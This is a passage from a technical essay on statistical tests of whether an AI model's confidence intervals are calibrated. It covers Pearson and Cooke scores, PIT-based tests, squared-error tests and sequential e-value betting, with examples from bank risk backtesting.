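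Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors gave the wrong coverage in small samples. In their simulations, only a Bayesian method that gave each group its own success rate worked at every sample size. The comparison favoured that method because they had generated the data from the same model, but the method is a reasonable choice when there are few groups.

A *mixed-effects model*, which estimates how much groups differ, is another option. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that it agrees with Miller's formula when all groups have the same internal correlation. If that correlation is much higher in some groups than in others, Miller's formula still estimates the right variance, while the mixed-effects model averages over these differences.

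Qiu estimates the correlation from other data. When 100 mathematics problems came from only ten templates, the usual 95% error bars contained the true score about half the time. Resampling whole templates, which works much like clustered standard errors, raised this to 85%, and using a correlation estimated from separate problems raised it to 93%. For programming tasks, Qiu used public results from earlier AI systems to predict how much noisier a test with few repositories would be, and three systems worked nearly as well as ten. An evaluator with twelve cities could similarly estimate ρ from an earlier model's intervals for other projects, although the new model's misses may be more or less correlated than the earlier model's.

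How the evaluator chose the groups matters too. Qiu divided 500 mathematics problems by subject and difficulty. When each simulated test used all the problems from twelve randomly chosen categories, the usual 95% error bars contained the true score only 58% of the time. When every test had the same mix of categories, they contained it 99% of the time. So if the builder works only in these twelve cities, and the test has the right share of projects from each, lasting differences between the cities don't add uncertainty to the average coverage, though a strike that affects several projects at once still does.

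### What a few misses can show

With three misses in sixty items, a permutation test can detect almost nothing. At least two of the three fall in the same city in 20% of shuffles, so that pattern is no evidence that the misses are related. The only convincing result would be all three misses in one city, which happens in 0.4% of shuffles. But even if the correlation were 0.3, that would happen only about 13% of the time. With eleven misses, the same test would detect that correlation 81% of the time.

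The order of three misses is hardly more informative. Two or more are next to each other in 10% of random orders, so only three in a row, which has a probability of 0.2%, would lead to rejection. When no miss directly follows another, the Markov statistic has terms for misses after a miss that would contain the logarithm of zero. Christoffersen and Pelletier explain how to calculate the statistic without those terms. Three isolated misses then give a value of about 0.3, which is little evidence for or against clustering.

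This problem is worse at high confidence levels because calibrated intervals miss less often. Calibrated 90% intervals average three misses in 30 items, while calibrated 99% intervals need 300 items to average three. An evaluator with so few misses shouldn't treat the items as independent just because they pass an independence test. It is safer to assume a correlation based on earlier tests and check whether the conclusion about coverage would change if the correlation were somewhat higher.

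## Getting more information from each item

If a model misses three of sixty items, a hit-or-miss record treats the other fifty-seven alike. For an interval from 90 to 140 million ounces, the silver deficit of 117.6 million was a hit, and 139.9 million would have been the same hit. A deficit of 141 million or 400 million would have counted as one miss. An evaluator who records where each true value fell relative to the forecast can often reach a verdict with fewer items. This requires the model to state more than one interval per question or the evaluator to assume something about the shape of the model's errors.

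### Intervals at several levels

Suppose the model in the invented example also gave a 50% interval for each of the sixty items. If it were calibrated, an average of 30 true values would fall inside the 50% interval, 24 would fall outside it but inside the 90% interval, and 6 would fall outside both. Statisticians call these ranges *bins*, and Pearson's test compares the counts in them with the expected ones:

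Q = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

For a calibrated model, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than the number of bins. With three bins, the critical value for a 5% false-alarm rate is 5.99.

If the model's errors are normal and all its intervals are too narrow by the same factor, a record with eleven misses would typically have counts of about 25, 24 and 11. Then

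Q = 25/30 + 0/24 + 25/6 = 5.0,

with a p-value of 8.2%. The same formula applied only to hits and misses gives a p-value of 3.1%, so adding the 50% interval has made the evidence look weaker. Pearson's test treats the bins as unordered categories. It takes no account of the fact that too few values in the middle and too many outside both point to narrow intervals, and its critical value has to allow for every other pattern as well.

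Campbell tried Pearson's test on simulated bank data, using four bins: losses beyond the 1% value at risk (VaR), losses between the 1% and 5% VaR, losses between the 5% and 10% VaR, and all other results. Each record covered one year of profits and losses with changing volatility, as in stock markets. Pearson's test rejected the worst of three risk models, which assumed constant volatility, in 33.3% of 1,000 simulations, compared with 25.5% for Kupiec's test on the 1% VaR. For historical simulation, which uses the past year's results as the forecast distribution, the figures were 14.8% and 11.8%. The third model used a weighted average of recent volatility and was accurate enough that both tests rejected it only about 5% of the time.

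The gains were larger when the bank always understated its volatility. With an understatement of 10%, Pearson's test had a power of 35.9% and Kupiec's had 19.4%. With 20%, their powers were 86.0% and 69.0%. But Kupiec's test is a weak baseline over one year. The one-sided exact test, which rejects at six exceptions instead of seven, would detect the same two errors 32% and 81% of the time, so most of the improvement didn't require the extra levels.

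Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2016), in *Multinomial VaR Backtests*, tested levels further into the tail. The lowest is 97.5%, and the others divide the remaining 2.5% evenly, so a test with four levels uses 97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375%. In their simulations, the bank assumed normally distributed losses, but the real losses followed a heavy-tailed t distribution with the same mean and variance. The table shows how often three of the tests rejected the bank's risk model.

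| True distribution of losses | Days | Exceptions at 99% only, one-sided | Pearson, four levels | Likelihood ratio, eight levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t, 5 degrees of freedom | 250 | 17.7% | 14.1% | 21.6% |
| t, 3 degrees of freedom | 250 | 13.5% | 13.7% | 35.4% |
| t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1,000 | 33.0% | 40.2% | 61.8% |
| t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1,000 | 22.3% | 55.6% | 87.7% |

With one year of data, Pearson's test was not clearly better than counting exceptions. Under a correct risk model, only about six losses would fall in the four tail bins combined, so each bin would hold very few. With 1,000 days, Pearson's test was clearly better. The likelihood-ratio test did better throughout because it uses the order of the bins. It assumes that the forecast distribution is wrong by one shift and one stretch, so it estimates only two numbers however many levels there are. Its false-alarm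 rate was 6.5% with 250 days, slightly above the intended 5%.

Testing at a single level can also miss a wrong model. Losses from a t distribution with three degrees of freedom exceed the normal distribution's 99% VaR more than 1% of the time, but they exceed its 97.5% VaR less than 2.5% of the time. A one-sided test at 97.5% rejected the bank's wrong model in only 0.3% of simulations, even with 2,000 days. Kratz and colleagues therefore recommend at least four levels. They also found that Pearson's test becomes unreliable with too many levels. With 64 levels and 250 days, it rejected a correct risk model 21.5% of the time.

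Asking an AI model for intervals at extra confidence levels takes little more than a longer prompt. An evaluator whose users rely on 90% intervals should choose levels around 90%, perhaps 50%, 80%, 90% and 95%, instead of copying the banks' choice.

### Cooke's score for ten questions

People who collect forecasts from human experts usually have fewer than sixty items. Many of them use the *Classical Model*, which Roger Cooke set out in 1991. Each expert answers about ten questions whose true answers the analyst knows, or soon will, and the analyst uses the resulting score to help decide how much weight to give the expert's other forecasts. For each question, the expert states three *quantiles*, values that the truth should fall below with probabilities of 5%, 50% and 95%. These create four bins with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, so with ten questions, a calibrated expert's bins contain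 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 true answers on average.

The score comes from the same kind of likelihood ratio as Kupiec's test, with four bins instead of two. If sᵢ is the share of answers in bin i and pᵢ its nominal probability,

LR = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and the calibration score is the p-value of this statistic under a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert with one answer below the 5% quantile, four on each side of the median and one above the 95% quantile has

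LR = 20 × [2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)] ≈ 0.89,

which gives a score of 0.83. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, point out that this is the highest score anyone can get on ten questions. A perfect score of 1 takes at least twenty. Other records give these results:

| Below 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% | LR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
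| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.56 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7.38 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Analysts often treat a score below 0.05 as a failure. An expert who misses three of ten items can still pass, even if all three true values are above the expert's 95% quantile.

Small differences in the score mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical 5% and 95% quantiles and differed only in four of their medians. On those four questions, one expert's median was exactly the true value. The method counts a true value equal to the median as lying below it, so this expert's record was 1, 6, 2, 1 and the score was 0.39. The other expert, whose medians were less accurate, scored 0.83. Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts shouldn't use the score to rank experts who all score above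 0.05. They also recommend at least fifteen questions, whereas Cooke suggested eight to ten.

On a ten-question test, a calibrated expert has a 3% chance of scoring below 0.05. The chance is 30% for an expert whose 90% intervals cover only 70% of the answers, and 75% for one whose intervals cover 50%. These are exact calculations that assume an expert's misses fall equally on both sides. Ten questions will therefore usually expose very poor calibration and usually miss anything milder. Very poor calibration is common. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) recomputed the scores of 453 experts from 45 published studies, which had a median of ten questions, and found that 75% of the experts scored below 0.05.

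Calleo also simulated experts with known faults answering thirty independent questions. For comparison, the right-hand column of this table adds a one-sided test that counts only misses of the 90% interval and rejects at seven or more.

| Expert's fault | Cooke's score below 0.05 | Seven or more misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| Intervals 80% of the right width | 22.9% | 33% |
| Intervals 65% of the right width | 65.0% | 79% |
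| Right width, but centre off by half a standard deviation | 53.8% | 12% |

For intervals that are simply too narrow, counting misses works better than Cooke's score, for the same reason that the 50% interval didn't help Pearson's test earlier. The median helps with bias. An expert who always guesses somewhat too low has many true values between the median and the 95% quantile, and a count of misses leaves those out. (Calleo's main subject is related questions, which raise the false-alarm rate of Cooke's score much as they do for a count of misses.)

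Critics object to using such scores as weights. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights reward experts for reporting their beliefs honestly, and how well the method performs on questions that weren't used to set the weights. Dharmarathne (2020), in *Exploring the Statistical Aspects of Expert Elicited Experiments*, argued that the method can give higher weights to some poorly calibrated experts, and proposed an equivalence test on the four bins instead. But in Calleo's simulations of panels of eight experts with twenty questions each, weighting by Cooke's score lowered the error on new questions by 13–19% compared with equal weights, provided the analyst didn't also tune a cut-off for excluding experts.

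These findings are compatible because weighting only requires the better experts to score higher on average. An evaluator deciding whether to trust one AI model has no other forecasts to average with the model's, and a score of 0.83 on ten questions is weak support for that decision.

### The full distribution

If a model states a whole probability distribution, the evaluator can record where in it the true value fell. The measure for this is the *probability integral transform* (PIT), which is the probability the model gave to values at or below the true one. Suppose a model forecasts the silver deficit as a normal distribution centred on 115, with a 90% interval from 90 to 140. Its standard deviation is 25/1.645 = 15.2, so the true value of 117.6 is 0.17 standard deviations above the centre, and the PIT is 0.57. An equally wide forecast centred on 155 would have a PIT of 0.007.

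A calibrated model's PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Checking for this even spread tests every interval at once. For example, 10% of the values should lie below 0.05 or above 0.95, and half should lie between 0.25 and 0.75. According to Valentin, a histogram of PIT values is U-shaped when the intervals are too narrow, has a hump in the middle when they are too wide, and slopes when the forecasts are biased.

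Berkowitz (1998), in *Evaluating the Forecasts of Risk Models*, proposed a test, published in its final form in 2001, that converts each PIT value into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution. A PIT of 0.5 becomes 0, and a PIT of 0.95 becomes 1.645. For a calibrated model, the converted values are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, whatever the shape of the original forecasts. The test compares the likelihood of the converted values under that mean and variance with their likelihood under the mean m and variance v that fit them best:

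LR = N × (m² + v − 1 − ln v)

The critical value is 5.99, or 7.81 in Berkowitz's version, which also checks whether successive values are correlated. In the invented example, eleven misses in sixty correspond to errors about 1.24 times as spread out as the model's intervals implied, or a variance of 1.53. If the sixty converted values had that variance and a mean of 0, LR would be 60 × (1.53 − 1 − 0.425) ≈ 6.3. The p-value would be 4.3%, which is stronger evidence of miscalibration than the 8.2% from Pearson's test on three bins.

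Berkowitz used simulated portfolios of stock options to argue that the test is powerful with as few as 100 observations. One risk model replaced the correct pricing formula with a straight-line approximation. With 100 observations, Berkowitz's test rejected this model 88% of the time, while Kupiec's test on the 5% VaR never did. Berkowitz's test rejected a better approximation, which allowed for curvature, 49% of the time. These results are impressive, but they concern particular errors in option pricing. The simulations also covered the same six months whether there were 50 observations or 250, so they don't show how power grows with a longer record. The false-alarm rate was also somewhat high, at 6.6% with 100 observations and 11% with 150.

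Berkowitz's test is two-sided, and it also reacts to bias. Valentin wanted a test that rejects only overprecision, and used *folded* PIT values for it:

V = |2 × PIT − 1|

V is 0 when the true value equals the model's median and approaches 1 in either tail. A true value lies inside the central 80% interval exactly when V is at most 0.8, so the share of V values up to 0.8 is the observed coverage of the 80% intervals, and the same holds at every other level. Valentin's version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the level where observed coverage falls furthest below the nominal level. It rejects the model if that shortfall exceeds

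√( ln(1/α) / (2N) )

where α is the false-alarm rate. At 5%, the threshold is 22.3 percentage points with 30 items and 12.2 points with 100.

With 60 items, the folded test fails a model only if its coverage falls short by more than 15.8 points at some level. A model's 90% intervals could cover 75% of the true values without failing at that level, whereas the one-sided binomial test rejects at 82%. Checking all levels makes up for only part of this lost sensitivity. If a model's errors are normal and its 90% intervals cover 79%, the folded test detects the problem about two-thirds of the time with 63 items, while counting misses detects it 80% of the time. Berkowitz had already objected to related tests that depend on the largest gap at any level, because they needed about 1,000 observations. The folded test is most useful when the evaluator doesn't know beforehand at which level the intervals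 will be too narrow.

The test can also detect bias, because a model whose intervals have the right widths but the wrong centres misses more often. Valentin writes that the test is effectively blind to bias and would pass such a model, which can't be right in general. If the centres are off by 0.8 standard deviations, coverage falls about 14 percentage points short at the confidence level where the gap is largest, and a test with 100 items would reject the model more often than not. Detecting bias helps people who rely on the intervals, since a badly placed interval does as much harm as a narrow one.

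### What squared errors save

When only the width is in doubt, the evaluator can use a simpler and stronger test. It needs one interval per item and assumes that a calibrated model's errors would be normal. For a 99% interval, the evaluator divides the width by 2 × 2.576 to get the standard deviation the interval implies. Dividing the distance between the middle of the interval and the true value by that standard deviation gives the *standardized error*. The evaluator then squares the N standardized errors and adds them up. For a calibrated model, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with N degrees of freedom.

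Consider again 99% intervals with a true coverage of 97%, which take 261 items to catch by counting misses. The errors are 2.576/2.170 = 1.187 times as spread out as the model claimed, so the squared errors average 1.187² = 1.41 instead of 1. The required N is the smallest for which a sum that a calibrated model exceeds only 5% of the time is one that this model exceeds 80% of the time. That happens at about 102 items, where the threshold is 126.6 and the model's sum averages 144. (A rule of thumb in Valentin implies 88 items, but it holds only for very small errors.)

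| True coverage | Spread of errors relative to the claim | Items when counting misses | Items with squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% instead of 90% | 1.31 | 63 | about 40 |
| 97% instead of 99% | 1.19 | 261 | about 102 |
| 85% instead of 90% | 1.14 | 262 | about 170 |

Much of the saving on 99% intervals, which looks the most impressive, comes from having counted misses at an inefficient level. If the same model had given 90% intervals that were too narrow by the same factor of 1.19, counting misses would have taken about 150 items. The builder, who needs to detect a true coverage of 85%, would get an answer after a little over four years instead of six and a half.

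In the invented example, if the sixty squared errors averaged 1.53, they would add up to about 92. A calibrated model's sum exceeds 79 only 5% of the time and 92 only 0.5% of the time. The count of eleven misses on the same items gave a p-value of 3.4%, so the squared errors would be much stronger evidence of overprecision.

Testing squared errors instead of counting misses saves the most items when intervals are too wide. If a model's intervals are twice as wide as they should be, the true values will lie unusually close to the middle, and a one-sided test on the squared errors needs only nine items for 80% power. Counting misses takes 29 items for 90% intervals and 299 for 99% intervals.

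### When the errors aren't normal

Counting misses is valid whatever the shape of the error distribution, but the squared-error test can make a calibrated model look overconfident or too cautious when its errors aren't normal. Suppose a model's errors follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom and its intervals account for this exactly, so it is calibrated at every level. An evaluator who converts its 90% intervals into standard deviations as if the errors were normal will find squared errors that average 1.47 in the long run. With 102 items, the test would reject this calibrated model roughly half the time. If the evaluator used its 99% intervals instead, the squared errors would average 0.58, and the same model would look too cautious.

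A single large error can also decide the result. With 102 items, an otherwise typical record exceeds the threshold if one true value lies more than about five claimed standard deviations from the centre. Such an error could come from dangerous overconfidence, or from answering in thousands when the question asked for millions. A count of misses would record one miss in either case. The largest standardized errors are therefore worth publishing with the result, so that readers can see whether it depends on one or two items.

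Berkowitz's conversion of PIT values avoids the assumption of normal errors, but it requires the model to state its whole distribution, not just three quantiles. If the true value lies above the 95% quantile, the PIT is somewhere between 0.95 and 1, and the evaluator has to decide where. As Hanea and Nane explain, Cooke's method gives each expert's distribution an outer limit, 10% beyond the range spanned by all the experts' quantiles and the true value, and spreads the last 5% of probability evenly between the 95% quantile and that limit. The method needs the limit to measure how informative the forecasts are. The limit doesn't affect the calibration score, but it would affect a test on converted PIT values. Depending on the limit, the same miss could have a PIT of 0.96, which adds 3.1 to a sum of squares, or 0.999, which adds 9.5.

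### Sound in the middle, wrong in the tails

The figure of 102 items is also correct only if the model is wrong by the same factor everywhere. Suppose instead that its forecasts are right out to the ends of the 90% interval, but 3% of true values lie outside the 99% interval instead of 1%. The extra misses are values that should have fallen between the ends of the two intervals. If the misses are distributed beyond the 99% interval as they would be for a calibrated model, the average squared error rises only from 1 to 1.09. Detecting that increase takes roughly 1,750 items, while counting misses at 99% still takes 261.

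The folded test does even worse. Its threshold is the same at every level, and a 2-point shortfall doesn't reach it until there are about 3,700 items. So an evaluator who chose one of these tests because it uses more information could pass a model even though extreme outcomes happen three times as often as it claims.

Berkowitz's answer was a second test that uses the exact size of losses in the tail and records all other outcomes only as "not in the tail". In the option simulations it did about as well as the full test, but it was noticeably weaker when the true volatility changed over time, because most of the record no longer contributed. Kratz and colleagues show that their likelihood-ratio test turns into this tail test as the number of levels grows without limit. With 250 days, even eight levels gave a power of at most 35% in the table above. For extreme intervals, using the full distribution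 gets somewhat more information from the same data, but the test still needs outcomes in the tail.

Conversely, Campbell warns that a test on the whole distribution could reject a risk model for errors nobody cares about, since a model built to describe extreme losses may describe ordinary days poorly. Choosing suitable bins is one way to prevent this. A supervisor interested only in losses beyond the 5% VaR can put all other outcomes into a single bin. An AI evaluator can likewise put every true value inside the 90% interval into one bin and divide only the misses among several.

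### Quantiles that contradict each other

All these methods assume that the stated quantiles could belong to one distribution, but human experts often give quantiles that could not. Hanea and Nane describe an expert whose 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are 3, 3 and 10, which implies a 45% chance that the value is exactly 3. Sometimes the question causes the problem. If an expert is asked how many of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased and gives a median of one, the 5% quantile can only be lower if it is zero, which taken literally means a 5% chance of a negative number of reefs. Analysts usually ask the expert to reconsider, or shift one of the values by a tiny amount, such as 10⁻⁸, so that the software accepts the answer.

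A language model's intervals can be more seriously inconsistent when each confidence level has its own prompt. In the study by Bahaj and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's 60% and 95% intervals had almost the same coverage. With separate prompts, a model's 95% interval can even be narrower than its 60% interval for the same question. A true value inside the 60% interval but outside the 95% interval would belong to no bin and have no PIT. If the evaluator sorts the quantiles before scoring them, the test applies to the sorted forecasts, which may be better than the ones users will see.

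Asking for all the quantiles in one answer makes contradictions easier to avoid and spot. Sampling the same question many times, as Epstein and colleagues describe, rules them out, because quantiles computed from a single set of answers are always in order. The evaluator has to decide how to handle contradictory answers before the outcomes are known. Discarding them is the worst choice, since a model may contradict itself most on the questions it understands least. If many answers are contradictory, the evaluator can still count misses at the one confidence level people will use, because that test needs only a lower and an upper bound.

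## Testing while the outcomes are still arriving

The outcomes of sixty items may take years to arrive, and an evaluator will want to know early if the model is miscalibrated. But the tests described so far are valid only if they are run once, after a number of items fixed in advance. If the evaluator repeats a test after each outcome and stops at the first rejection, the chance of rejecting a calibrated model rises above the test's stated error rate.

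### What repeated looks do to an ordinary test

In a 1978 paper, *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, the statistician Stuart Pocock tabulated the effect for a two-sided test at the 5% level, on normally distributed data with equally spaced looks:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
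| 1,000 | 53% |

A false alarm is certain if the number of looks is unlimited. Pocock adds that the results are broadly similar for other types of data.

The exact binomial test for 90% intervals has the same problem to a lesser degree. An evaluator who runs the one-sided test after every item, up to the sixtieth, will reject a calibrated model 14.5% of the time, compared with 3.4% for a single test at the end. If the eleven misses in the invented example are again items 8, 17–20, 29, 38–40, 47 and 55, the evaluator would reject the model at item 20, because five misses in twenty give a p-value of 4.3%.

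Many researchers check their results before they finish collecting data. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

### A fair bet against calibration

One solution is to replace the p-value with an *e-value*, which Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. It works like the winnings from a bet. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets it on each item in turn, against the claim that the model is calibrated. Each outcome multiplies the stake by

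(probability of the outcome under the alternative) / (probability if the model is calibrated).

The *alternative* is the true coverage that the evaluator suspects. For example, the small models of 2024–25 gave 99% intervals that covered 65% of the answers. Against that alternative, a miss multiplies the stake by 0.35/0.01 = 35, and a hit multiplies it by 0.65/0.99, or about 0.66. If the model is calibrated, the average factor is

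0.01 × 35 + 0.99 × 0.6566 = 0.35 + 0.65 = 1,

so the bet is fair and the stake has no tendency to grow. If coverage really is 65%, misses are common and the stake soon becomes large.

To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the evaluator rejects the model when the stake reaches 20. The first miss raises the stake to 35 if it comes on the first item and to 23 if it comes on the second, so either is enough to reject the model. If the first miss comes on the third item, the stake rises only to 15 because the two earlier hits shrank it, and the evaluator needs a second miss to reject.

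The earlier four-item test, which rejects at any miss, has an 82% chance of detecting 65% coverage. The betting test has a 63% chance within four items and needs seven items to reach 82%. But with the betting test, the evaluator can check the results after every item and doesn't have to decide beforehand when to stop.

### Why the stake rarely reaches 20

The guarantee comes from *Ville's inequality*, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If Mₙ is the stake after n items and the model is calibrated, then

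P(Mₙ ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α.

With α = 0.05, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the evaluator looks.

To see why, suppose the evaluator stops betting as soon as the stake reaches 20, or after some last item if it never does. Every bet was fair, so the expected final stake is still 1. If the stake reaches 20 with probability q, those cases contribute at least 20q to the expected value, and the other cases can't offset this because a stake is never negative. So 20q can't exceed 1, which means q can't exceed 5%, however late the last item is.

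The guarantee also holds if the intervals are too wide. Misses are then rarer than the nominal level implies, so the average factor is below 1 and the stake tends to shrink. The test is therefore one-sided, because the stake tends to grow only when the intervals are too narrow.

### The price of looking freely

In the invented example, the evaluator might bet against a true coverage of 79%. A miss then multiplies the stake by 0.21/0.10 = 2.1, and a hit multiplies it by 0.79/0.90, or about 0.88. Eleven misses and forty-nine hits leave a stake of

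2.1¹¹ × 0.878⁴⁹ ≈ 5.9,

well short of 20, although the one-sided test on all sixty items rejects the model. It would take thirteen misses to finish above 20.

The final stake doesn't depend on the order of the misses, but the highest stake does. In the order above, the stake peaks at 14 after item 40. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026) point out in *On E-Backtesting* that an evaluator can report 1 divided by the highest stake as a significance level that accounts for repeated checks of the results. Here that is 1/14, or about 7%.

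If the true coverage is 79%, the stake reaches 20 within sixty items 62% of the time, while a single test at the end has a power of 74%. Sequential testing needs about 90 items for 80% power, compared with 63 for the single test, but half the time the evaluator rejects the model within 47 items. Part of the power is lost because the 5% limit on false rejections also covers checks after the sixtieth item, which never happen if testing stops there. Within sixty items, a calibrated model has only a 2.4% chance of reaching 20.

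The evaluator can use that reserve by testing more items, which an ordinary test doesn't allow after a disappointing result. The stake of 5.9 carries over to item 61. If the true coverage is 79%, typical growth would bring the stake to 20 after about 23 more items.

Betting also gives an interval for the true coverage that is valid at every look. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, calls this interval a *confidence sequence*. The evaluator bets separately against each possible value of the coverage, and the interval contains the values for which the stake is below 20. If each starting stake is spread evenly over all alternatives, the 95% interval after eleven misses in sixty is about 63% to 94%. The ordinary interval, which is valid for only one look, was 69.6% to 90.5%.

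### Choosing or learning the alternative

A bad choice of alternative can't raise the false-alarm rate above 5%, but it can make the test useless. This table shows five possible bets against 90% intervals. The last column assumes that the true coverage is 79%.

| Alternative coverage | Factor for a miss | Factor for a hit | Stake after 11 misses in 60 | Items for typical growth to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
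| 85% | 1.50 | 0.94 | 5.3 | 75 |
| 82% | 1.80 | 0.91 | 6.7 | 60 |
| 79% | 2.10 | 0.88 | 5.9 | 57 |
| 70% | 3.00 | 0.78 | 0.8 | 93 |
| 61.5% | 3.85 | 0.68 | 0.02 | never |

The last column is ln 20, about 3.0, divided by the average growth per item in the logarithm of the stake. For the 79% bet, that growth is 0.21 × ln 2.1 + 0.79 × ln 0.878 ≈ 0.053, which gives 57 items.

An evaluator who bets on very bad coverage, such as 61.5%, will usually lose the stake if the model is only moderately bad, because each hit shrinks the stake too much. Betting on 85% coverage is much safer, because the stake grows only somewhat more slowly than with the best bet. In the example, no single assumed coverage would have raised the final stake above 6.7, even if chosen with hindsight.

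The evaluator can also learn the alternative during the test, provided each bet uses only earlier outcomes. One method is to set the suspected miss rate before each item to (misses so far + 1)/(items so far + 2). In the example, the final stake is then 0.84, because the early bets are little better than guesses. Starting as if there had already been two misses in ten items raises the final stake to 2.5. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) recommends a similar approach for weather forecasts, using a distribution fitted to the earlier results. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) provides e-values for whole forecast distributions, based on whether the PIT values are spread evenly.

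Another option is to divide the starting stake among several alternatives and add up the results. An equal split among 85%, 79% and 61.5% would leave 3.7. The total from an equal three-way split is always at least a third of what the best alternative would have produced with the whole stake.

Oestmann and Dickhaus simulated what happens when a bank's supervisor learns from the wrong past data. In one case, the bank's risk forecasts varied at random and were usually too high, but sometimes too low. A supervisor who set each bet from the results of earlier bets reached 20 within 1,000 days in only 0.4% of runs. One who compared the current forecast with all past losses, and so bet more when that forecast looked low, reached it in 6.4%. In another case, the true risk rose and fell while the forecast stayed constant. A supervisor who learned from the whole record reached 20 in 2.8% of runs, compared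 with 18.8% for one who learned from only the last 50 days. Even the better methods usually failed to detect the problem, so a supervisor who learns from past data still needs a good guess about what might be wrong.

### Monitoring a robot

Valentin used a betting test to monitor a simulated robot that found its position from beacons. The robot's software represented its position by a cloud of 500 weighted guesses, but didn't know that the robot was slowly drifting to one side. At each step the monitor picked a random direction, worked out a 90% interval for the robot's position along it, and updated the stake according to whether the true position was inside. It raised an alarm when the stake passed 20. Valentin ran 500 steps with each of three amounts of drift, twenty times each:

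| Drift | Runs with an alarm | Median step of the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 0 of 20 | – |
| Baseline | 3 of 20 | about 330 |
| Twice the baseline | 9 of 20 | about 143 |

Larger drifts led to more and earlier alarms. But the monitor missed even the largest drift in 11 of 20 runs, even though it had far more items than most AI evaluators will ever have. Valentin doesn't report which alternative hypothesis the monitor used, and warns that a wrong one can delay or prevent detection.

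Valentin also writes that the absence of alarms at half the baseline drift matches the intended false-alarm rate. This is weak evidence, because the software was wrong about the drift in those runs too, and a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise no alarms in twenty runs 36% of the time. The guarantee on the false-alarm rate comes from Ville's inequality.

In a second trial, on a year of temperature forecasts, the stake passed 20 between days 100 and 150 and later fell back. An evaluator who had chosen 20 as the limit should still reject the forecasts, because the guarantee applies to the highest value the stake reaches.

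### Monitoring a bank's worst losses

Banks now use *expected shortfall*, which is the average loss on the worst days, such as the worst 1%. Oestmann and Dickhaus studied a betting test for it that Wang, Wang and Ziegel had proposed. Each day's e-value is the amount by which the loss exceeds the value at risk (VaR), divided by 1% of the average excess that the bank forecast for the worst 1% of days. On most days the loss doesn't exceed the VaR, so the e-value is zero and a supervisor who had bet the whole stake would lose it all. The supervisor therefore bets only a fraction λ each day, and the stake is multiplied by 1 − λ + λ × (e-value).

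They simulated how many days the test needs for 80% power at a limit of 20, if the bank understates both its VaR and its expected shortfall by the same percentage:

| Understatement | Days, normal losses | Days, heavy-tailed losses (t, 5 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84 | 176 |
| 40% | 141 | 360 |
| 30% | 276 | 868 |
| 20% | 653 | 2,343 |
| 10% | 2,861 | more than 6,000 |

If a bank reports half its true risk, the test should detect this within months, but detecting a 10% understatement takes more than eleven years, even when losses are normally distributed. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) extends the approach to banks that report expected shortfall but not value-at-risk, though the stake then grows more slowly.

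Oestmann and Dickhaus recommend a limit below 20, because a correct forecast with normal losses reached 20 in only 0.16% of their simulations. With a limit of 3.5, the false-alarm rate was 3.7% over 1,000 days, and the 10% understatement took 1,708 days to detect. Ville's inequality guarantees only that the false-alarm rate at that limit is at most 29%, and the rate was much lower here because the bets were small and adjusted using the data. In the invented example, where the evaluator bets the whole stake against 79%, a calibrated model would have a 16% chance of failing within thirty items at a limit of 3.5. An evaluator should use a lower limit only after simulating the exact betting rule.

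### Wald's test and a few planned looks

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a similar test in the 1940s. His *sequential probability ratio test* multiplies the same factors but also has a lower limit, at which the evaluator stops and accepts the model. For a false-alarm rate of about 5% and a power of about 80%, the limits are roughly 0.80/0.05 = 16 and 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. The fixed test of 90% against 79% coverage always takes 63 items. By Wald's approximate formula, the sequential test takes about 36 on average if the true coverage is 79%, and about 31 if it is 90%.

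This reduction in test items is large, but the test only compares two coverage values. The model is accepted if the first twelve items are all hits. A model with 85% coverage, at which the builder begins to lose money, would pass almost two-thirds of the time. In the invented example, the stake stays between 0.30 and 14, so Wald's test would not have reached a decision after sixty items.

Medical trials more often check the data at a few planned points, with a stricter threshold at each check so that the total false-alarm rate stays at 5%. With 90% intervals, an evaluator could check after thirty items and reject the claim of calibration if there are seven or more misses, then check again after sixty and reject it if there are eleven or more in total. The table compares this plan with the other two tests.

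| Test on up to sixty items | False-alarm rate | Chance of detecting 79% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One look after item 60 | 3.4% | 74% |
| Looks after items 30 and 60 | 4.9% | 76% |
| Bet on every item, limit of 20 | 2.4% | 62% |

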